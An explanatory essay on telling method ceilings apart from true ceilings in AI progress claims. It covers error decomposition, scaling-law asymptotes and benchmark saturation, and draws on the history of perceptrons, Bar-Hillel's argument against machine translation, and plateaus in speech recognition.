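# Distinguishing method ceilings from true ceilings in AI progress claims

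## What a plateau is and what can cause one

A plateau in artificial intelligence (AI) is a period of time, or a range of added resources, over which measured performance barely improves. The measure may be the share of test questions a program answers correctly, the share of spoken words it transcribes incorrectly, or how badly it predicts the next word of a text. Plateaus are common and have several possible causes, only one of which is a limit of the task itself. Researchers, funders and journalists have often concluded, sometimes correctly, that a plateau means performance cannot rise much further.

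A program that reads handwritten digits from photographs of envelopes might stay at 95% correct for two years for several reasons. The remaining 5% may be scrawls that could be a 1 or a 7, with nothing in the photograph to show which. The program has then reached the *true ceiling*, the best performance any method could reach on the task, given the information available to it. Or the program may be too crude to use the detail that distinguishes the two digits, however many examples it sees. It has then reached a *method ceiling*, the best performance one method or family of methods can reach with unlimited data and computing power. If the postal service stopped paying for new examples, and the same program would improve with more of them, the plateau is a *resource limit*. Finally, the clerks who wrote the answer key may have got 5% of the digits wrong, so that a perfect reader would also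 score 95%. A limit that comes from the test is a *measurement ceiling*.

A true ceiling is defined relative to the information available to the program. If a program that reads postcodes can see the whole envelope, it can use the name of the town to settle many doubtful digits. The extra information changes the task and so raises the ceiling. Anyone who claims that a task has a true ceiling therefore has to say which inputs the claim assumes.

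### Where the error comes from

Statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of learning from examples, makes these distinctions exact. R(f) is the average error of a predictor f on new cases, and R\* is the lowest average error that any predictor could achieve. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard name for R\*, the Bayes risk, which is also called *irreducible error*. It is above zero whenever cases with the same input can have different answers. If nine in ten patients with the same symptoms have influenza, the best possible guess from those symptoms is still wrong one time in ten.

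A real system adds three further errors. Its designers choose a class of models, for instance all neural networks of a certain size and layout, and the best member of that class, f₁, may fall short of the best possible predictor. They have a finite sample of examples, so the member that fits the sample best, f₂, may differ from f₁. And the training procedure may stop at some other member, f₃. The error of the finished system is then

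R(f₃) = R\* + [R(f₁) − R\*] + [R(f₂) − R(f₁)] + [R(f₃) − R(f₂)].

The bracketed terms are, in order, the *approximation error* (the model class is too weak), the *estimation error* (there is too little data) and the *optimisation error* (training fails to find the best model). The first two are older, and the survey *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) splits the error above the Bayes risk into only those two. Bottou and Bousquet's *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* (2008) added the third for problems where computing time runs out before the data does. *Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (2025) recounts their argument that, on such problems, a rough fit to all the examples can beat a precise fit to some of them.

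Irreducible error sets the true ceiling. Approximation error sets a method ceiling, because more examples don't help a model class that cannot represent the answer. Estimation error shrinks as the sample grows, so a plateau caused by it is a resource limit. Optimisation error causes a resource limit if training stopped early for lack of computing power, but a method ceiling if the procedure settles on a poor solution however long it runs. The sum does not include a measurement ceiling, because R is the error on the real task and a test only estimates it.

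A richer model class lowers the approximation error, but on a fixed sample it usually raises the estimation error because it can fit more chance patterns in the sample. A weak method can therefore beat a strong one when there is little data. Someone who runs a single system sees only the total error, not its four parts, so they need evidence beyond the flat curve to tell the causes apart.

### The asymptote of a scaling law

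Researchers often try to read the limit off a *scaling law*, a formula that relates error to resources. The simplest form is

L(n) = E + A·n^(−a),

where L is the error or loss, n is the amount of some resource, such as training examples, and E, A and a are positive numbers that researchers choose to fit their measurements. As n grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and L approaches E, the *asymptote* of the curve. With a = 0.5, each quadrupling of n halves the remaining distance to E.

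The best-known law of this kind comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022). They trained over 400 language models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), on 5 to 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They then fitted the formula E + A/N^α + B/D^β to the final losses, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. The second term is the loss added by the network's limited size, even if it is perfectly trained, and the third is the loss added by limited data and limited training. They wrote that the first term, E, "should correspond to the entropy of natural text", meaning the unpredictability that would remain even for an ideal predictor. On that reading, E is the irreducible error.

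The measurements alone cannot show that E is the true floor. Reading E that way assumes that this family of networks, made large enough and trained on enough text, would predict as well as anything could. If some approximation error remains at every size, or some optimisation error at every length of training, the fit includes it in E. A theorem in *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) shows that, in one theoretical model of scaling and under its assumptions, the "irreducible" loss in the formula depends on what the network's architecture can express. So even a perfect estimate of E shows only that the true floor is at or below E, and the curve does not show how far below.

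*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a change of method can lower an apparent limit. The researchers used only 200 million tokens of web text but put no limit on computing power. With the standard recipe, more passes over the text or more parameters eventually made the loss worse, and the best loss they reached was 3.75. They then raised weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small, to as much as 30 times its usual strength. The loss now fell smoothly as the number of parameters grew, towards a fitted asymptote of 3.43. Training several 300-million-parameter networks separately and averaging their outputs lowered the asymptote to 3.34, or 3.27 after retuning, and increasing both the number and the size of the networks lowered it to 3.17. These asymptotes are extrapolations, but an actual group of three networks also beat 3.43,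 so that figure was not the limit of what could be learned from the 200 million tokens.

Because Kim and colleagues held the text fixed, those asymptotes also include the estimation error from a 200-million-token sample. When they separately extrapolated to unlimited text, the asymptotes of their recipes fell between 1.89 and 1.96. They note that, in theory, these would coincide if every recipe reached the Bayes-optimal error given infinite data and computing power. Asymptotes would be expected to agree if all the methods had reached that floor, but they could also agree if the methods shared a weakness.

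E is also hard to estimate. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from one of Hoffmann and colleagues' plots and refitted the formula. They got 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03, instead of the original 1.69, because the original fitting program had stopped too early. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the same formula to results on another collection of text, C4, and its coefficients put E at about 1.87. Estimates from different collections should differ somewhat, since one collection can be less predictable than another. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) gives E two labels, one for the training text and one for the test text, because the minimum loss depends on both.

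E is even harder to estimate from small experiments. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, repeated a fit on independent samples of 128 training runs, using models of 4 to 34 million parameters. The fitted curves were similar near the data, but the estimates of E varied widely. Far above the asymptote, a curve with a slightly higher E and a slightly steeper exponent looks almost the same. The fitted exponent also depends on how E is treated. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that leaving E out of a fit to six language models changes the exponent by nearly a factor of two.

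What a researcher assumes about E can determine which of two methods appears better. Lourie and colleagues compared two places to put the normalisation layers, which keep signals at a steady scale, in a transformer, the network design behind most language models. When each design had its own asymptote, the one with normalisation after each block of computation ("post-norm") appeared to win at sizes beyond those tested, but when the two shared an asymptote, the other design stayed ahead. They preferred the other design, partly because it did better near the sizes tested, where the fits are most reliable. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) uses the same E for two systems that learn from images and text, because both have the same examples and objective. It rightly calls this "a structural assumption", since both systems face the same irreducible error but one or both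 may be unable to reach it.

### Two methods on one task

Suppose a task has an irreducible error of 3%, and two methods are trained on n thousand examples. Method A has an error of 20% + 30%·n^(−0.5), and method B has an error of 5% + 60%·n^(−0.5).

| Training examples (thousands) | Error of A | Error of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 65% |
| 4 | 35% | 35% |
| 16 | 27.5% | 20% |
| 100 | 23% | 11% |
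| 10,000 | 20.3% | 5.6% |

A researcher who knows only method A sees its error fall from 23% to 21.5% as the data grows from 100,000 to 400,000 examples. She fits a scaling law and finds an asymptote of 20%. The fit is perfect, and all her forecasts about A will be correct. But the lowest achievable error on the task is 3%, so if she concludes that no method can get below 20%, she is wrong by 17 percentage points.

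A colleague invents method B and tries it on 1,000 examples. It scores 50%, compared with 65% for method A, so he drops it. The rate of improvement would have been a better guide than the score. Between 1,000 and 2,000 examples, B's error falls by 17.6 points and A's by 8.8. But real measurements are noisy, a second test costs money, and researchers seldom run one on a method that starts 15 points behind.

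The example also shows why the cause of a plateau matters in practice. At 100,000 examples, A's 23% error consists of 3 points of irreducible error, 17 points due to the method and 3 points that more data would remove. For B's 11%, the corresponding figures are 3, 2 and 6. More data could therefore remove more than half of B's error but little of A's. Even B's asymptote of 5% is 2 points above the irreducible error.

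Something similar happens in reinforcement learning for language models, where a model attempts problems and receives a reward for correct answers. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 hours of processor time to compare training recipes, mostly on mathematics problems. For each recipe, they fitted an S-shaped curve with a ceiling on the share of held-out problems solved. The ceilings differed, and some recipes that did better than others with little compute did worse with more. A model allowed to write up to 32,000 tokens per attempt improved more slowly at first than one limited to 14,000, but later overtook it. Using larger batches of problems had the same effect.

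A method ceiling can have a mundane cause. In the system Khatri and colleagues studied, the software that generated answers and the software that updated the model computed slightly different probabilities, and the mismatch was worst in the network's last layer. When they used more precise arithmetic there, the fitted ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61, a gain larger than the margin of about 0.02 between repeated runs of their final recipe. More computing power would not have taken the old recipe past 0.52, and an observer could easily have blamed the model or the mathematics. The same change made little difference to a model of that size in the final recipe, which combined several improvements, so the ceiling evidently depended on the whole combination of choices.

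Their extrapolations were also accurate. In the longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours predicted performance out to 100,000. Accurate predictions like this, which are sometimes cited as evidence that a limit is real, support that conclusion only for the recipe that produced the curve.

### When a test stops separating models

Scores on a test can stop rising while the models that take it keep improving. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare language models. They say a benchmark shows *stagnation* when its top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable, and *saturation* when those scores are also close to the highest the benchmark appears to allow.

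Akhtar and colleagues grade benchmarks with a saturation index. They divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the gap's standard error, which is how much the gap would typically shift by chance because the set of questions is finite. The result is R (unrelated to the R in the error decomposition), and the index is exp(−R²). The index is near 1 when the gap is small relative to its standard error and near 0 when it is large. They count 0.7 and above as high saturation and 0.9 and above as very high.

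On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, which leaves almost no room for improvement. The index is 0.92. On LiveBench, whose makers update the questions regularly to keep them out of training data, the top five models scored about 79%, within 1.1 points of each other. Its index is higher, at 0.99, even though the models still missed a fifth of the marks. Akhtar and colleagues describe LiveBench as a case of stagnation, but readers have to look at the scores themselves to tell stagnation from a nearly solved benchmark. The index doesn't separate the two because it uses the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling, so the top models always count as near it.

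Stagnation alone is not enough to identify its cause. Akhtar and colleagues list limits of the models, noise, and an insensitive or faulty test as possible explanations, and add that later advances may end the stagnation. They cite OpenAI's finding that many of the tasks models kept failing in SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, had automatic checks that rejected working solutions.

Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. Age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those older than five years, a modest trend that was not statistically significant by itself. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because more questions mean a smaller standard error and so a lower index. Keeping the questions private made no visible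 difference, but only four benchmarks did so, which is too few to be conclusive. Benchmarks with open-ended questions were no less saturated than multiple-choice ones. Benchmarks written by experts seemed to resist saturation better than others of similar age.

The count of 29 depends heavily on how test size enters the formula. To keep the few enormous benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues calculated the standard error using the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself, so the 500 problems of MATH-500 count as about 22. With all 500, its index drops from 0.92 ("very high") to 0.14 ("low"). When they recalculated the index for the whole collection with full test sizes, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same grade. The ranking barely changed, with a correlation of 0.92 between the two versions, so the study is more reliable for comparing how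 saturated benchmarks are than for counting how many are saturated.

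## Two limits argued from principle in the 1960s: perceptrons and machine translation

Two famous claims from the 1960s about the limits of AI rested on reasoning about what a machine could do in principle, not on a flat progress curve. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proved theorems about perceptrons, an early kind of neural network. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher and logician at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, used one sentence about a toy box to argue that computers could not translate as well as people.

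### Why a perceptron cannot compute exclusive-or

In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built the Mark I Perceptron, a machine that learned to classify simple images from a 400-pixel camera. In a single-layer perceptron, fixed detectors each cover a few points of the image and output 1 if those points show a certain pattern and 0 otherwise. The perceptron multiplies each output by a weight, adds up the results and answers "yes" if the sum exceeds a threshold. Training changes only the weights. Rosenblatt showed that his training procedure finds suitable weights for a task if they exist, which left open which tasks have them.

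Exclusive-or does not, if each detector covers only one input. The task is to answer "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Call the weights w₁ and w₂ and the threshold θ. The four possible inputs then require:

- (0, 0), answer no: 0 ≤ θ
- (1, 0), answer yes: w₁ > θ
- (0, 1), answer yes: w₂ > θ
- (1, 1), answer no: w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ

Adding the inequalities for (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Because θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ, which contradicts the requirement for (1, 1). More training cannot help, because no weights meet all the requirements.

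Adding one detector that covers both inputs and returns 1 only when both are 1 solves the problem. With weights of 1, 1 and −2 and a threshold of 0, the perceptron then gives the right answer in all four cases. What a perceptron can compute therefore depends on how much of the image a single detector covers.

### Parity and connectedness

In *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*, Minsky and Papert (1967) turned this observation into a general theory, which they expanded into a book two years later. They defined the *order* of a property as the smallest k for which a perceptron can recognise the property using detectors that each cover at most k points. Exclusive-or has order 2. Some properties that look complicated also have a low order. For example, a solid figure is convex if no two of its points have a midpoint outside it, so detectors that cover three points are enough.

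Parity, or whether the number of black points is odd, is the worst case. On an image of n points it has order n, so at least one detector must cover the whole image. If detectors covering at most K points were enough, each could be rewritten as a weighted sum of detectors that respond only when all their points are black. Shuffling the points does not change the parity, so one can average the weights over all shufflings and every answer will still be correct. Each detector's weight then depends only on how many points it covers, and the total becomes a polynomial of degree at most K in the number of black points. That polynomial must be above the threshold at every odd number and at or below it at every even one, so it changes sides n times between 0 and n. A polynomial of degree at most K can do this at most K times, so K must be at least n.

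The weights also become unmanageable. If the sum must exceed 2 for odd numbers and fall below 0 for even ones, the average weight on detectors covering 20 points must be larger than 2²⁰, or about a million. This lower bound doubles with each additional point.

A figure is connected if it is all in one piece. The order of connectedness grows without limit as the image gets larger, at least in proportion to the square root of the number of points. By a related theorem, a perceptron whose detectors are each confined to a small region of the image cannot compute connectedness, and the proof closely resembles the one for exclusive-or. It uses a long figure whose two ends can each have one of two forms. The original figure is in two pieces, changing either end alone joins them, and changing both ends separates them again. Because no detector covers both ends, each change adds the same amount to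 the sum whatever form the other end has. If each change alone pushes the sum over the threshold, both together must do so too, and the perceptron wrongly classifies the last figure as connected.

These impossibility results still stand. They apply to machines with one layer of adjustable weights whose detectors cover a limited number of points or a limited area. They do not show that the tasks are hard. Alongside the theorems, Minsky and Papert published a short conventional program that tests connectedness by following the edges of the figure, and it has to remember only two positions in the image at a time. The program proved that the limit belonged to the method.

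Rosenblatt's colleague David Block objected in 1970 that people also fail at these tasks when they have to answer at a glance. For example, nobody can see whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots. The failure was therefore not a problem for someone who wanted to model human perception, as Rosenblatt did, but it mattered more to someone who wanted a useful machine.

### The conjecture about more layers

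The 1967 paper also described a way around this limit, a two-layer network that computes parity with only n + 1 simple units in its first layer. The first unit responds if more than 0 points are black, the next if more than 1 are, and so on. The second layer adds their outputs with alternating weights of +1 and −1. If three points are black, three units respond and the sum is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. If four are black, the sum is 0.

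In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) wrote that they did not understand two-layer machines very well and that their main proof technique did not carry over to them. They were nevertheless "quite certain" that deeper geometric properties would remain out of reach. For connectedness, they conjectured that a two-layer machine would need an enormous number of units, close to the number of closed curves one can draw on the image. They called their view that extending perceptrons to many layers would be "sterile" an "intuitive judgement", and said that confirming or rejecting it was an important research problem.

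The guess reflected a real obstacle. Researchers knew that networks with more layers were more powerful, but nobody had a good procedure for training them. When a one-layer machine makes a mistake, the error comes from the weights feeding its output. With another layer in between, it is unclear how much of the error comes from the earlier weights. Rosenblatt had listed this among his unsolved problems in 1962.

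*Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) popularised a solution, backpropagation. It replaces the all-or-nothing threshold with a smooth curve, so that a small change in any weight makes a small change in the error. It runs an example through the network, measures the error at the output and works backwards, layer by layer, to calculate how the error would respond to each weight. It then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Units in the middle layers, called *hidden units*, can thereby become detectors that nobody designed.

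A network with one hidden unit can compute exclusive-or. In Rumelhart and colleagues' example, the hidden unit responds only when both inputs are 1, and it connects to the output with a weight of −2. Each input also connects directly to the output with a weight of 1.

| Inputs | Hidden unit | Sum at the output | Answer (threshold 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | yes |
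| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | no |

This is the extra detector from the one-layer case, except that a network can now learn it. Rumelhart and colleagues added that, given enough hidden units and the right connections, a network can perform any mapping from inputs to outputs. Minsky and Papert already knew this, since one can always assign a separate unit to every figure. The new result was a way to find useful hidden units by training. In *Learning Representations by Back-Propagating Errors* (1986), the same three researchers wrote that backpropagation differs from the older perceptron procedure in its ability to create useful new features.

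The new method lacked the old guarantee that training would succeed, and it could be slow. In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) pointed out that a network in one of the published experiments needed 2,232 presentations to learn exclusive-or, a task with four possible inputs. He asked whether one should be more impressed that it learned at all or that it learned so laboriously. By 1996, however, NCR was using Bell Labs' neural networks to read handwritten digits in its commercial cheque-reading machines, according to *Between the Booms* in Communications of the ACM.

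Minsky never accepted that the 1969 limits had gone away. In a later interview he called it a "false rumor" that a different training method had overcome them, and complained that the rumour had stopped people from studying what networks with many layers but no loops can do. Researchers now face that question again with language models that must answer in one pass. Minsky was right that a better training rule, such as backpropagation, cannot make a network compute something its structure rules out. But he and Papert were wrong to judge in 1969 that extending perceptrons to many layers would be sterile.

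### Did the book end the funding?

According to a common account, *Perceptrons* halted neural-network research for more than a decade. In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Muehlhauser (2016) quotes Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook, as saying that research funding "soon dwindled to almost nothing" because of *Perceptrons*.

The sociologist Mikel Olazaran disputed this in a 1996 history of the controversy. He argued that the proofs could be interpreted in several ways, and that the conclusion that neural networks had to be abandoned prevailed more because of the rise of symbolic AI than because of the theorems. Symbolic AI, a rival approach that programs computers to manipulate symbols by explicit rules, was becoming established in his account, with its own authority and access to funding.

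The dates at least partly support him. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had moved on to signal processing by the mid-1960s. Funding for another large project, at the Stanford Research Institute, ran out in 1966. Rosenblatt was already struggling to raise money for bigger machines. A book published in 1969 cannot have caused any of this, although many of Minsky's arguments against perceptrons had been well known since the late 1950s. The book may well have made a revival harder.

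Papert admitted that there was "some hostility" behind *Perceptrons* and that he had believed perceptrons were wasting funds. He also said that more than half of the book was about what perceptrons can do. He thought AI researchers were looking for one mechanism that would explain all intelligence, so they took a result about particular tasks as a judgment on neural networks in general.

AI as a whole grew in the 1970s. Membership in the main American society of AI researchers rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978, according to *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* in Communications of the ACM. Neural networks lost ground within a growing field, so their lack of progress in that decade was largely due to limited resources.

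### The box in the pen

In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1960) relied on an example rather than a theorem. His example was a short story in which Little John looks for his toy box and finds it: "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing instrument or an enclosure where small children play, and many languages have different words for the two. Anyone who knows English picks the enclosure at once. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to do the same.

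His argument has four steps:

1. A high-quality translation must choose the right meaning of each ambiguous word.
2. For some words the surrounding text does not settle the choice, and a reader has to know facts about the world. Here the fact is that toy boxes are bigger than writing pens and smaller than playpens.
3. A computer does not have this knowledge, and nobody can supply it.
4. So fully automatic translation cannot match a qualified human translator.

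Bar-Hillel aimed the second step at Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had helped start research on machine translation. Weaver had suggested that a program could determine a word's meaning by looking at enough words on either side. Bar-Hillel replied that this works for intelligent readers, who use what they already know. A program that only matched related words would get "The pen was in the inkstand" right and "The inkstand was in the pen" wrong, since both sentences contain the same words.

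Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually objected to the third step by suggesting that the machine be given the knowledge. He answered that this would require a "universal encyclopedia", an idea he called "utterly chimerical". People know infinitely many facts. Someone who knows that there are eight chairs in a room also knows that there are more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People infer such facts when they need them instead of storing them, and nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine draw the inferences a person would draw in the same circumstances.

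Bar-Hillel qualified some of his claims carefully but overstated others. He admitted having no idea how often such sentences occur, was willing to assume they were rare in some scientific texts, and limited his conclusion to "the foreseeable future". Yet he also wrote of a last few per cent "beyond the reach of every conceivable effort", and two years later Bar-Hillel (1962) held that the quality of fully automatic translation would "never approach" that of qualified humans. "Imaginable", "conceivable" and "never" are claims about all methods, but he had examined only those of his own time.

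Human translators showed that the task could be done, and Bar-Hillel's argument depended on them. In the terms used for the digit reader, he had shown that a program with only a dictionary and the paragraph it is translating has an irreducible error. A program that also has general knowledge has more information and so a higher ceiling, just as knowing the name of the town helps in reading a doubtful postcode. The remaining question was whether a machine could acquire that knowledge.

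### The ALPAC report

Many specialists found the critique persuasive. Oettinger (1963), who worked on machine translation, agreed with its main outlines. In 1966 the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), sponsored by the US Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the Central Intelligence Agency, published its review of the field. In the passage Muehlhauser reproduces, the committee found that nobody had yet produced a machine translation of general scientific text and that "none is in immediate prospect".

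This claim was more modest than Bar-Hillel's and better supported. It described what existing systems had achieved and were likely to achieve soon. But American funding for machine translation largely ended after the report, so the slow progress of the following years had an obvious cause besides the task's difficulty and could not count as further evidence that the task was impossible.

### How machines acquired the knowledge

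Bar-Hillel was right to doubt that people could write the encyclopedia. Researchers spent decades trying to write down background knowledge for language programs, and according to Communications of the ACM, these efforts failed. But he wrongly assumed that someone would have to write the knowledge down for the program. A program can also extract it from text that people wrote for other purposes.

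IBM researchers took this route in the late 1980s, when they extended their statistical methods for speech recognition to translation. To translate an English sentence e into French, a statistical system looks for the French sentence f with the highest value of

P(f) × P(e | f).

The first factor is the probability of f as a piece of French, which the system estimates from French text. The second is the probability that e is its English counterpart, which the system estimates from documents that exist in both languages, such as the proceedings of the Canadian parliament. Nobody enters any facts about boxes, but the system still picks up some knowledge of the world because sentences about ordinary situations are more common than sentences about absurd ones. But early systems counted sequences of only about three words, too short to connect the box with the pen.

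Bar-Hillel knew of statistical work and thought little of it. *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (Bar-Hillel, 1960), the survey that included his demonstration as an appendix, has a section headed "A Critique of the Overestimation of Statistics and the 'Empirical Approach'". His scepticism was reasonable in 1960, when computers were small and machine-readable text was scarce.

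Neural networks replaced phrase counts in the 2010s. BLEU, a common measure, scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short word sequences it shares with a human one. On a set of news articles translated from English to French in 2014, a statistical system scored 33.3, and a group of neural networks that Ilya Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le trained at Google scored 34.8. In 2017 the first transformer scored 41.8 on the same test. These averages show general progress, but they are a poor measure of how systems handle rare ambiguities, since a wrong word for "pen" barely changes the score of a long text.

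Large language models made the most difference to Bar-Hillel's example. They learn to predict text of every kind and can translate without a separate translation system. They routinely translate his "pen" as a playpen, but this is weak evidence because textbooks have repeated his sentence so often that the models have probably seen it discussed. They also handle new sentences of the same type, which is better evidence that the third step of his argument has failed. Handling a few ambiguous words still falls far short of his full standard, which was the quality of a qualified translator on any text without a human editor.

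This progress had different causes at each stage, and more computing power alone would not have produced it in the dictionary-based programs of 1960. Statistical translation was a new paradigm because it learned from examples instead of following linguists' rules, and it became practical only when enough translated text existed in digital form. Neural translation was a new class of model, trained on much the same kind of data, that could take the whole sentence into account. Large language models kept the transformer design and added scale and far more varied text, including a great deal about toys, children and the sizes of things.

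### A theorem and an argument

Minsky and Papert stated exactly which machines their theorems covered. A reader in 1969 could have checked whether a proposed network belonged to that class, and would have found a two-layer solution to parity already in print. The error was to extend the conclusion to machines for which nobody had a proof. Anyone who cites an impossibility result against a new system has to check whether the proof covers that system.

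Bar-Hillel's argument came with no such description. Its first two steps concern the task and have held up well, since good translation does require knowledge of the world. The third is a judgement about how machines can acquire knowledge, though it looks like another fact about the task. It covered only the ways he had considered. A critic in 1960 could have accepted everything he said about the pen and still asked why a machine could not learn about pens by reading. Nobody could have demonstrated such a machine then, so the right conclusion would have been that existing methods had reached their ceiling and that the ceiling of machine translation was unknown. Bar-Hillel came close to this conclusion in 1962, when he reported the view that the field was unlikely to escape its impasse "without a radical change in the whole approach".

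## Speech recognition: a long plateau and a forecast of the data it would take to end it

John R. Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, had chaired ALPAC. In 1969, three years after the committee's report, he published a letter, "Whither Speech Recognition?", in the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*. In the abstract, which the IEEE (2021) reproduces in a set of slides, he called general-purpose speech recognition "far away" and special-purpose recognition "severely limited". Good programs could then recognise about 100 words with 95% accuracy.

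Pierce's argument resembled Bar-Hillel's. Pierce held that people guess much of what they hear from their sense of what a conversation is about, rather than identifying speech sound by sound. Furui (2015), in *Whither Speech Recognition?*, recounts one of Pierce's examples: on a noisy train, a native English speaker can follow a conversation that a foreigner fluent in English cannot. Pierce concluded that a machine able to type whatever it heard was "simply impossible" without intelligence and knowledge of language comparable to a native speaker's. According to Furui, Pierce's letter stopped speech recognition research at Bell Labs for several years.

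### Hidden Markov models and the error record

Researchers score a recogniser by its *word error rate*. They align its output with a correct transcript and calculate

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / (words in the correct transcript).

Suppose a speaker says "it was in the other room" and the program writes "it is in other room now". The program has substituted "is" for "was", deleted "the" and inserted "now", which is three errors on six words, or an error rate of 50%.

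From the late 1970s, the leading systems used *hidden Markov models*. They looked for the word sequence with the highest P(words) × P(sound | words), a rule that IBM later adapted for translation. The first factor came from counts of short word sequences in text. To calculate the second, the system cut the recording into short slices, one every 10 milliseconds, and described each slice by a few dozen numbers. It treated each speech sound as a chain of states, typically a beginning, a middle and an end. At each slice, the speaker either stayed in the same state or moved to the next, with learned probabilities, so the same chain could fit slow and fast speech. The states are "hidden" because only the sound is observable. Each state had a *Gaussian mixture*, a weighted sum of bell curves, which gave the probability of a slice's numbers if the speaker was in that state.

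Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations between strangers, became the standard hard test. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Saon, Kuo and colleagues, 2015) lists the results up to its own, and later papers from Microsoft and IBM add newer ones.

| Year | System | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Hidden Markov model | 43% |
| 2000 | Cambridge University, hidden Markov model | 19.3% |
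| 2004 | IBM, hidden Markov model | 15.2% |
| 2011–2014 | Several groups, early deep neural networks | 12–14% |
| 2015 | IBM, deep neural networks | 8.0% |
| 2016 | Microsoft, deep neural networks | 5.8% |
| 2017 | IBM, deep neural networks | 5.5% |
| 2021 | IBM, deep neural networks | 4.3% |

The test recordings differ, especially in the early rows, so small gaps between results mean little. Progress slowed after 2000, and by the middle of that decade speech researchers were writing that it was levelling off well short of human performance. Government-sponsored evaluations of telephone speech also wound down in those years, so reduced effort may explain part of the plateau.

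In 1996, according to *Learning string edit distance*, the same technology had a word error rate above 45% on Switchboard conversations but below 5% on read speech. People were far better at both. Lippmann (1997), in *Speech recognition by machines and humans*, found that machines often made more than ten times as many errors as people even on clear, read speech. Human listeners were therefore an *existence proof* that the plateau could not be the true ceiling, since they already performed better.

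### A field tuned to one method

In *Towards increasing speech recognition error rates*, Bourlard (1995) blamed the way researchers chose their projects. He argued that years of tuning had brought the leading systems to a local minimum of the error rate, where any small change makes results worse but a very different design might do better. Almost any new enough approach would raise the error rate at first, so a field that pursued only methods with lower error rates would suppress the ideas it needed. He developed the argument with Hynek Hermansky and Nelson Morgan in a 1996 paper. The same problem occurs in the earlier worked example, when a researcher drops Method B because it starts 15 points behind.

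Around 1990, researchers used neural networks with one hidden layer to predict the states of a hidden Markov model. In *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012) write that the benefit was too small to seriously challenge Gaussian mixtures, and that neither the hardware nor the learning algorithms of the time could handle networks with many hidden layers and large amounts of data. Networks survived mainly as a source of extra inputs for conventional systems. Morgan was among those who kept working on them. In *Reducing errors by increasing the error rate*, Morgan, Ellis and colleagues describe a recogniser for broadcast news that combined a neural network with conventional models.

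Bourlard's argument explains how a plateau can last, but it gives little help in choosing what to try next, because bad ideas raise the error rate too. A researcher with a promising method that raises the error rate needs some other sign that it will eventually outperform existing methods, such as how quickly it improves with more data.

### Moore's forecast

Roger Moore, a British speech researcher, measured that rate of improvement for the dominant method. Moore (2003), in *A Comparison of the Data Requirements of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, asked how much recorded speech a recogniser would need to match a human listener. He ran no new experiments. He took published results from a French group, Lori Lamel, Jean-Luc Gauvain and Gilles Adda, who had trained broadcast-news recognisers on amounts of audio ranging from ten minutes to 140 hours. When he plotted the error rate against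 the logarithm of the hours, the points lay close to straight lines:

word error rate ≈ a − b·log₁₀(hours).

Each tenfold increase in data therefore removes about the same number of percentage points. In one series, the error fell from 26.4% with 8 hours to 21.0% with 140, or about 4.3 points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, removing the remaining 21 points would take nearly five more tenfold increases, for a total of about 10 million hours. Moore estimated that an error rate near zero would take 3 to 10 million hours based on the group's 2000 results, and 600,000 to 800,000 hours based on its 2002 results.

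He then estimated how much speech people hear. For young children he used studies that had recorded families at home. For adults he guessed at two hours of conversation a day and added 3.7 hours of radio and television. This gave about 10,000 hours by the age of ten and 150,000 by the age of 80, though he stressed that the adult figure was rough. The recognisers would still get between 10% and 20% of words wrong if trained on as much speech as a ten-year-old has heard. They would need between 4 and 70 human lifetimes of speech to bring the error rate close to zero.

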